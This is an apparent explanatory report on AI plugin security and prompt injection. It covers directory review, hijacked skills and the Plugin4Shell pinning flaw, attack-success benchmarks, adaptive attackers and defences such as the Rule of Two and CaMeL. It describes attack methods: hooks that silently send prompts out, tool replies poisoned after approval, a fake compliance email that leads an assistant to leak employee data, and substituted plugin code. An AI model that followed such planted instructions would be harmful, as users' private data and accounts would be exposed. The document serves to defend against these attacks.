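Reviewers sign in with a demo account that the developer provides, which must work without a code sent by text message. Because the developer knows which account the reviewers will use, a dishonest one could program the server to behave well only for that account, much as some diesel cars cut their emissions only when they detected a test.

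Most newly published plugins don't appear on the directory's main pages. Users find them by searching for the name or following a direct link, and OpenAI promotes a few. This should limit how many people a bad plugin reaches in its first days, unless its developer can advertise it elsewhere.

Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI works with selected developers to review these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. These criteria don't include security or privacy, and OpenAI warns organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own privacy, security or vendor review. Its name also makes the badge easy to confuse with the identity check that every developer in the directory has to pass. Someone choosing between two email plugins can reasonably take the badge as a sign that one works well, but not that its developer will keep their mail safe.

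It isn't always clear how OpenAI applies its rules. The October 2026 version of its plugin guidelines bars plugins from enabling the "execution of money transfers, crypto transfers, or investment trades". Yet a November help page from OpenAI covers trades made with a plugin from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI advises users to check with Coinbase before retrying a trade whose outcome is unclear, and warns that disconnecting the plugin doesn't cancel a submitted trade.

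Neither document explains how the Coinbase plugin fits the rule. OpenAI may have made an exception for a partner or changed the rule after October, or the plugin may send the user to Coinbase to complete the trade. A company that read only the guidelines could wrongly conclude that its employees can't start a trade from ChatGPT.

### More to inspect than a manifest

In 2023, a reviewer could read a plugin's manifest and its list of requests in a few minutes. The plugin's code ran on the developer's server, so it couldn't act directly on the user's computer. A Codex plugin can now include files that the agent copies to the user's computer and programs that run there.

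According to OpenAI's security whitepaper, such a package may contain hooks as well as skills, apps and MCP servers. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set moment, such as when the user submits a prompt, before or after the agent uses a tool, or when the agent asks for permission.

Hooks need particular attention because the model doesn't decide whether to run them. Suppose a code-formatting plugin has a useful hook that corrects spacing after every edit and needs no internet access. Another version could add a hook that runs whenever the user submits a prompt and sends the text to a website. The model might refuse to send the text if asked, but the hook would send it anyway.

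OpenAI therefore advises organisations to check which commands any servers and hooks in a package start, which credentials they need, which websites they contact, and which events trigger the hooks. In the example, checking for websites would expose the second hook, because a tool that corrects spacing has no reason to contact one.

A reviewer also has to consider a plugin's parts together, since each may be fine on its own. For example, a skill might tell the agent to keep notes about a project in a file, while a hook backs up a folder to the developer's server. If the notes go into that folder, the plugin sends the developer a running summary of the user's work.

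OpenAI scans the skills in its public directory. It does not vet companies' custom MCP servers, but it blocks known malicious domains and monitors calls to these servers. Companies are responsible for most of the reviewing of packages they build or get from elsewhere.

### After approval

Suppose OpenAI approves a plugin that tracks parcels. Its one tool takes a tracking number and returns a delivery date. The developer later sells the business, and the new owner changes the server so that each reply also contains instructions for the model to collect the user's address and phone number. The tool's name, description and input field haven't changed, so it still matches the copy OpenAI stored.

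OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its documentation, telling developers that it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation" and that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. Developers can fix the server's software or change what its tools return without a new review, as long as the tools still work as published. This helps honest developers, who may need to fix a bug within the hour, but it also means that OpenAI approves a plugin's description more firmly than its behaviour.

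There are four main ways to narrow the gap, which the table compares.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The platform hosts the plugin's code | The developer changes the program without the platform knowing | The program may fetch data or instructions from elsewhere |
| The platform records a fixed version | Someone replaces files that a reviewer has approved | A remote server can still change, and security fixes wait for approval |
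| The platform rescans the plugin regularly | A changed description reaches the model unchecked | The server changes its behaviour but not its description |
| The platform asks the user or an administrator again | New powers take effect unnoticed | People approve the change without reading it |

**Hosting.** If the platform runs the parcel plugin on its own computers, the new owner can't change the program without uploading a new version, which the platform can inspect first. OpenAI lets people host plugin apps on its ChatGPT Sites service, though a Site may connect to an outside MCP server. Hosting works best for small, self-contained tools. The parcel plugin still has to get the parcel's location from a delivery company, and no delivery company will move its whole tracking system to OpenAI's computers.

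Recording a fixed version works well for skills, scripts and other files, because software can check that every character is unchanged. But recording a version can't prevent changes to a server that someone else runs.

**Rescanning** is OpenAI's main remedy for listed plugins. OpenAI periodically fetches each server's list of tools and compares it with the published one. If the parcel company adds a tool for redirecting deliveries, users don't get it until it passes automated checks. If the company rewrites the description of the tracking tool, the old description stays in use until the new one passes. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass, so mistakes in the process tend to delay an update rather than let it through.

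This makes it much harder to get a harmless description approved and then replace it with a poisoned one. But software can approve the changed tools without human review, and the scanners tested in *COPEX* did little against descriptions that altered the details of a user's request. OpenAI is stricter about skills and the server's address. Changing a skill requires a new review, and moving the server to a different domain requires a new plugin. Neither rule would stop the parcel company's new owner, who bought the domain along with the business.

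For custom MCP servers, OpenAI requires an administrator to approve new or modified actions before anyone can use them. If the permissions behind a connection have changed, ChatGPT also stops the call and has the user sign in again. Asking the administrator or user again makes sense in these cases because the change gives the plugin new abilities. Asking about every update would be less useful, since someone with 20 plugins that each change once a month would get 240 requests a year, mostly about bug fixes.

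None of the four would reliably catch the new owner of the parcel plugin, because the plugin depends on live replies from a server the platform doesn't control. The platform can still limit the damage by withholding the user's address from the plugin or by treating the server's replies as untrusted text.

### Hijacked skills

Skills and scripts are easier to freeze than servers, but someone still has to freeze them. Many coding agents install plugins from catalogues called marketplaces. A marketplace often points to a repository, an online folder that holds a project's files and their history, and whoever controls the repository can change the plugin.

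The security company AIR built a malicious skill to test how far it could spread. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the skill became popular and gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents. In a second project, AIR examined skills already in use and counted 925 that were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

AIR sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. The figures count the agents the skills reached, not the people who lost data. Even so, they suggest a skill's popularity is poor evidence of its safety, since the test skill was popular and malicious.

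### Plugin4Shell

The usual defence against a hijacked repository is pinning. Git, the program that manages most of these repositories, gives each saved version of a project a 40-character code computed from its contents. A marketplace reviews one version and records its code, and the agent is supposed to install only that version, even if the repository later changes. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to such changes.

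In September 2026, AIR revealed a flaw in how four major coding agents installed pinned versions of plugins. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a Git branch, a line of work whose contents can change, can have a name identical to a version's identifier. When the two clash, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

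AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent can install the substituted code without the user doing anything. The code then runs with the same access to that computer as the agent. The attacker must control the repository, which a dishonest author already does and others can do by stealing an account or taking over an abandoned project. This seems realistic given AIR's count of hijacked skills.

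The marketplaces could do little about the flaw, because the mistake happened inside the agent after the marketplace had supplied the correct code. They could have accepted only plugins from hosts that forbid such branch names, which in practice means GitHub, but this would have excluded hosts that the agents officially support and would not have protected Gemini CLI.

The simple repair was to have the agent check the plugin's version after fetching it and stop if the version is wrong. AIR told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the companies' responses with their public pages on 27 September.

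| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| Copilot (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | No reported fix by late September |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product for most users |

Anthropic repaired the flaw quickly, but its release notes covered dropped connections and scrolling and did not mention the repair, so administrators could not use them to judge whether the update was urgent. According to Digital Matters, none of the four companies had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track such problems.

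AIR also describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents, meaning the first in how plugins reach users rather than in the agents or models. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier work on attacks that used hijacked skills and took the same route. Plugin4Shell matters more narrowly because it showed that organisations that had carefully reviewed and pinned their plugins were relying on a check the agents did not perform.

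### What a company can restrict

A company's administrators can add their own review before employees install a plugin. On OpenAI's Enterprise plan, employees can use plugins by default, but employees can't upload their own or create plugins that use MCP servers unless an administrator allows it. Administrators can make a plugin available, install it for everyone or disable it. They can also give different roles different plugins, such as an accounting plugin that only the finance team can see.

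Administrators also control what happens when an app gains new actions. OpenAI lets them enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none until an administrator has reviewed them. The last choice takes the most work, but it prevents an app that could only search for files from gaining the ability to delete them without review.

Field limits can keep email inside a company, and they can also restrict the GitHub app to fetching issues from the company's own projects. This keeps private work separate from strangers' projects and reduces the number of places where the model might encounter a prompt injection. An employee who needs to look something up in a public project will have to do it without the app.

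ChatGPT's settings for custom MCP servers don't apply to Codex when it runs in a terminal or code editor. Administrators can use a separate policy file to restrict Codex's sandbox, its approval settings and the MCP servers that employees may turn on. If a company blocks a server in ChatGPT but not in this file, the server may still be available to its programmers, who often have access to its most valuable systems.

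Administrators can also import a whole marketplace from GitHub, and ChatGPT then updates the imported plugins daily. This saves work and delivers security fixes quickly. But if someone hijacks the repository, the daily update could deliver their changes too, so a cautious company might import from a copy that only its own staff can edit.

GitHub has taken a related approach with Copilot. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that administrators can now require all skills, hooks, MCP servers and other extensions to arrive through plugins. They then have one route to monitor instead of five or six. The setting's value depends on how well the plugins are reviewed, and is limited if the agent installs a different version from the one reviewed.

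Logs can reveal changes that a review missed. OpenAI provides larger organisations with records of each app call, including what ChatGPT sent and what the server returned. In the parcel example, the new instructions would appear in the log even though the tool's description had stayed the same. A person or program has to read these logs, and because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days, the company also has to download them regularly.

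### Removing a plugin

OpenAI can remove a plugin from its directory at any time without notice, and it investigates reports from users. If it suspects an app is malicious, it can disable the app immediately, block further calls to it and notify the administrators of affected companies. Because calls to apps go through OpenAI's platform, blocking them should protect even people who don't hear about the problem.

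Plugin files are harder to recall once they are on a user's computer. Codex keeps installed plugins in a local folder, and changes to the plugin directory can take up to six hours to reach that folder. OpenAI's whitepaper describes emergency measures for apps and their interactive displays but doesn't mention deleting skills or hooks that Codex has already copied. A company that learns of a malicious plugin should therefore check its employees' computers as well as the directory.

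Removal can also disrupt other work. Several plugins may share one app, so an administrator who disables the Slack app to stop a bad plugin may break the weekly report that another plugin prepares. OpenAI shows the affected apps before the administrator confirms. Disabling only the plugin avoids this, but if the plugin has already misused the Slack connection, the administrator will probably want to disconnect Slack too and have employees reconnect later.

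## Training models to ignore instructions in what plugins return

Reviewers can't know what a plugin's server will send next month, and even a plugin from an honest developer fetches emails and web pages that nobody has reviewed, so some hostile text will reach the model. AI companies train the model to ignore this text and use separate programs to screen the incoming text or the model's tool calls. These defences now stop most of the attacks that the companies know about, but they do much worse against attackers who can keep rewording an attack until it works.

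### One stream of text

A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. When Dana asks her assistant which emails still need an answer, the sequence contains the platform's instructions, then Dana's question, then her emails. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for testing agents, writes this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is outside data. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as information. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in d.

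The platform marks where each part begins, but the model processes all the tokens the same way. Nothing forces it to treat "forward this to the accountant" differently in an email than in Dana's own message, so it has to learn the difference from training. Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, but current language models have no equivalent.

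Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this problem in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced plugins. They called it indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the model will read it instead of talking to the model. They classified the possible harms, such as data theft and fraud, and demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

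### An order of authority

One defence is to have the platform label each message with a role and train the model to give the developer's system messages the most authority, the user's messages less, and tool results the least. The training data includes conversations in which a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking one, along with the response the model should give. It also needs examples without a conflict, or the model may learn to ignore useful text such as a tool's documentation.

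This only works if the labels are correct. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins of a different kind, which add a chatbot to a website, often for a small business. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025.

Eight of the add-ons, used by about 8,000 of the websites, let the visitor's browser supply the conversation history and did not check it. A visitor could therefore forge messages, including system messages. This made attempts to misuse the chatbot, such as getting it to write code, three to eight times as successful.

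Fifteen of the add-ons could also collect text from the website to help the chatbot answer questions, but they did not separate the owner's product descriptions from material such as customer reviews. About 13% of the online shops that the researchers checked had already exposed their chatbots to such text from outsiders. Most of the add-ons also did not label the collected text as coming from a tool. When an add-on labelled the text incorrectly, planted instructions made the chatbot take on unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 25% when the text was labelled correctly.

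Strict system prompts could stop the chatbots from doing unrelated tasks, but they did little to stop attackers from making the chatbots use their tools with values the attackers chose. The makers of the most popular add-on fixed its flaws after Kaya and colleagues reported them, but many of the other add-ons remained vulnerable.

Software around the model can also treat an attacker's action as the user's. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One involved poisoned memory. Another affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. The assistant did not check that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Training can't easily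 prevent this, because the model receives what looks like a genuine request from its user.

Even with correct labels, an attacker can avoid an obvious conflict with the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as adding a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's example is an email that poses as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting, much like the one in the ShadowLeak attack. It claims that the assistant has full authorisation to send an employee's details to a "compliance validation system".

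The user in this test had asked the model to research the day's emails about a new employee process, so the planted task looked like part of the job. The attack worked 50% of the time. A rule that the user outranks the email doesn't help much if the model thinks the user would want it to follow the email.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also show the model many attacks during training and reward it for completing the user's task without following them. This takes more attacks, and more varied ones, than people can easily write by hand. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

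In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports that the new model resisted 99.79% of such attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it with attacks from the same automated approach it used in training. A model could learn to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red generates without learning to resist others. Results from the security company Gray Swan, which used attacks written by people, are somewhat reassuring. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is about a threefold reduction, compared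 with 18-fold in OpenAI's test.

### Classifiers

A classifier can scan a plugin's reply before the main model acts on it, or check the tool call the model proposes afterwards. Anthropic does both in Claude Code's auto mode, and calls the scanners for incoming text "probes". An attack then has to get past the probes, the model and the check on its tool calls.

A scanner learns from examples of malicious and harmless text. The harmless examples should include some that look suspicious, such as a news article that quotes a prompt injection, or the scanner will block too much harmless text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft offers a scanner called Prompt Shields and also uses "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart so that the model can recognise it.

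Meta combines a scanner called PromptGuard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which audits what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark, but notes that such a benchmark differs from the products a security team has to protect.

OpenAI is sceptical of scanners because they don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Recognising the restructuring email as malicious would require knowing that the company has no such compliance system. OpenAI considers this the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Checking tool calls instead has the earlier problem that a harmful call may look exactly like a wanted one.

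Classifiers can also interfere with other safeguards. One of Anthropic's classifiers looks for requests related to cyberattacks and passes them from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. In a demanding coding test, every successful prompt injection against Fable 5.1 came through a response from Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier did not pass on requests at random. Even so, the classifier sent many hostile requests to a model that was easier to fool.

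### How a test works

Many current tests resemble AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service, with 97 tasks for an agent to carry out. A typical test in the bank goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file.
2. The tester plants an instruction in the file to send money to the attacker's account.
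3. The agent reads the file and uses its tools.
4. A program checks whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker received any money.

Testers repeat this with many combinations of tasks and planted instructions to calculate an attack success rate. They also calculate a usefulness score, the share of tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks. They need this score because an agent that refused to open any files would have an attack success rate of zero but could not do tasks that require reading them, such as paying a bill.

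The measured success rate also depends on how testers judge success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for several kinds of agent, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler rule-based check. Newer or more capable models were not consistently more resistant. By the judge's count, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weaker model may have a low rate because it tries to follow the attacker's instruction and fails.

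Many benchmarks reuse a fixed set of attacks, which makes models easy to compare. However, *AutoPI* notes that real attackers aren't limited to that set, and that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned the benchmarks' results.

### Attackers who adapt

The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues. They designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, including training methods and classifiers. Automated attackers proposed a prompt, observed the defended model's response, and used the result to improve the next attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) summarises the outcome as a rise in attack success from nearly 0% to over 90%.

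The original low rates were accurate for the attacks the defences' creators had tried. But attackers can respond to a defence only after it is published or released, so testing only with older attacks leaves out their response, which matters most.

More recent tests show the same pattern, although some models have become much harder to fool. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker was allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack each time, the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%. On 284 of the tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents.

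Adaptive attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application. The success rates were 40.6% and 7.9% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 96.9% and 83.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 5's resistance is therefore more useful to people who mainly worry about unwanted write actions than to people who rely on its answers.

Testing a model against a weak attacker can make it look safer than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that most research groups keep their attack tools private to prevent misuse. The only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker it found, Meta's Siren (unrelated to Anthropic's sandbox test), had very little success even against older models. However, a group of cooperating AI agents found prompt injections that worked on leading models. More capable models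 also seemed better at cooperating this way, so models may become better attackers as they become harder to fool.

### Results from autumn 2026

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. Its benchmark reuses about 1,800 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. They cover coding, ordinary tool use, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a new model resists attacks tailored to it.

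The table compares results from this benchmark with those from harder tests. "Success" means that at least one of the attempts worked.

| Model | Type of tool | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools and screen control | 15 | No | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and screen control | 15 | No | 8.5% | OpenAI |
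| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Coding, tools and screen control | 15 | No | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with auto mode | Browser | 10 | No | 0 of 110 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with probes | Coding | 200 | Trained on the same scenarios | 36 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | Coding | 200 | Trained on the same scenarios | 40 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser | Up to 64 | Yes | 30.7% | *BrowseSafe++* |
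| GPT-5.5 | Browser | Up to 64 | Yes | 65.2% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Browser | Up to 64 | Yes | 92.9% | *BrowseSafe++* |

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than the other two models. Anthropic turned off its prompt-injection protections for this test, whereas OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. Scores can change when the benchmark or the way it is run changes. Opus 5's first reported result was 2.0% after 15 attempts, but it rose to 4.8% after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks and Anthropic changed how it ran the test.

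The coding results come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive assumption, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target. The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Even with the probes on, the share of individual attempts against Fable 5.1 that succeeded rose from 2.05% with an earlier version of Shade to 12.80% with the stronger version.

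Shade's results are less useful for comparing different companies' models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports a Shade test of another model, warns that the attacker learned by attacking Claude models and may behave differently against others.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

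1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this comes to

1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 63.4%.

Cutting the success rate to 0.1% per attempt lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to about 9.5%, but with 1,000 attempts the chance is back to 63%. A tenfold improvement in the model therefore helps a lot only if the attacker can't easily make ten times as many attempts.

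The formula assumes the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A published rate is usually an average over many scenarios, some easier to attack than others. As an extreme example, suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times in every scenario still succeeds in only one.

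Real results show a smaller effect from repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%.

Adaptation can have the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed on later ones. The next table compares the formula's predictions, based on the first-attempt rates in *BrowseSafe++*, with the actual results.

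| Model | Success of the original attack | Prediction for 64 independent attempts | Measured with up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

The formula greatly overestimates the danger for Sonnet 5 and underestimates it for the other three. Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5.5 against the original attacks but much better against adaptive ones, so a buyer who compared only single-attempt rates would have picked the model more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The formula is useful for showing that retries matter, but it can't replace testing a model with 64 adaptive attempts.

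Attackers outside a laboratory may not find out why an attempt failed, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. But they can send the same email to many people instead of attacking one person many times. If 100,000 assistants read it and it works on 0.1% of them, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. That average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, though a company that detects the first few attacks may be able to block the rest.

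### How low is low enough?

Some people think attack success rates are now low enough for ordinary use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Progress over 2026 has been fast. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts, even with safeguards. In a similar test in September, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probes in two of 14 scenarios.

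OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses to comply. Employers give people email accounts even though people fall for fraudulent emails, but they usually limit what each person can do alone. By that standard, someone who uses an assistant to summarise newsletters probably has little to worry about, because few skilled attackers would make 200 attempts against them and the worst likely result is a bad summary.

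Security researchers often use a stricter standard. Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lower attack success rate doesn't fully answer Schneier's objection that nobody knew how to defend against the attacks. The database fix described above blocks an entire type of attack however often someone tries, whereas a model that resists 99.9% of attacks still gives attackers a reason to keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

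The Opus 5 results support the stricter standard more strongly than the headline suggests. The model resisted every attack in those browser scenarios but gave way in all 40 coding scenarios against the stronger version of Shade, even with probes on. The two tests used different tools and attackers, so the results don't contradict each other, but a company can't assume that a model that resists every attack in one test will do so in the other.

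Current attack success rates seem acceptable for a plugin that can only fetch recipes, but too high for an agent that can read a company's customer records and send email, because a thief has good reason to keep trying and one success may be enough. Such an agent needs limits on its actions that still hold when the model has been fooled.

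## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the model's actions

In a March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI assumed that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. It compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers get refunds by lying about a late parcel, so the company also uses software to cap how much anyone can get back, whether or not the worker notices the lie. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the limits a person would have in its place.

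Researchers have designed plugin layers on the same principle. These layers can give stronger protection than training, but they usually make the assistant less useful.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to decide where to put such limits. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email that the model reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as opening a link or sending a message. An attack needs both. A model that reads hostile web pages but can only write answers on the screen has a source but only a weak sink.

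A developer can list a plugin's sources and sinks without knowing what an attack will look like. In ShadowLeak, the source was an email and the sink was a web request. If the agent had been unable to contact unfamiliar servers, the attack would have failed however the email was worded.

Companies mostly limit what an assistant can do rather than what it can read, since few people want an assistant that can't read email or web pages. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases of data theft demonstrated against products including ChatGPT and GitLab's chatbot. The vendors fixed almost all such problems promptly, usually by closing the route that let the data out. OpenAI's link protection closes the route through web addresses. ChatGPT's apps and Canvas also run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask the user to approve them.

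### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and a model that follows them reads the private data and sends it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft.

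Willison worries most about people who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. A single tool can create the same risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, open private projects, and publish changes where an attacker could find them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

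- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changes that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

Suppose Dana's assistant can read her email, search the web and send messages. Reading email has two of the properties, because her mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Searching the web also has two, because it brings in strangers' text and every page request can send data out. The table shows the result of applying both rules to the possible combinations of tools, assuming that the chat itself contains nothing private. The last row adds a tool for deleting email.

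| Tools switched on | Private data | Untrusted text | Outside communication | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search the web | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send messages | No | No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search the web and send messages | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read email and search the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
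| Read email and send messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Read and delete email | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Forbidden |

Both rules forbid an assistant from reading and answering email without supervision, which is what many people want one to do. Meta suggests three alternatives. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The third seems the most practical for Dana, because a trusted sender's account can be hacked and a test environment has none of her mail.

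An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. Meta's example agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently turns off outside communication before opening internal systems. The cloud version of Codex similarly installs packages online and then works offline.

A combination that both rules allow can still cause harm. If an assistant can search the web and send messages, text on a web page could make it send spam, even if it has no secrets to leak. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover spam, false answers or the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a bad draft without thinking.

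### Making the plan first

The two rules restrict which tools an assistant has. Another approach keeps all the tools and restricts how much the text they return can affect the next call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this.

In the simplest design that still lets the agent read untrusted text, the model plans every action before reading any of it. Asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", it plans one call to read today's calendar and a second to email John Doe's address, with the body left blank until the calendar has been read. The platform fixes this plan and carries it out. A prompt injection in a meeting invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan was already fixed when the model read the calendar. It can still change the body, so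 the boss may receive a false schedule.

For some tasks, the platform can also restrict the output of the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. The platform can give each file to a separate model that can answer only whether the file is an invoice. The most an attacker can then do with a malicious file is have it included in the email, which they could also have achieved with a fake invoice.

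### Two models

Many tasks need a longer answer than yes or no. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

Ordinary software passes results between the two models. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model sees only the name and can ask the software to display email-summary-1 to the user. A prompt injection in the email may corrupt the summary, but the summary never reaches the model that can act.

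*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of a weakness that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there even though every step was part of the plan.

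### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

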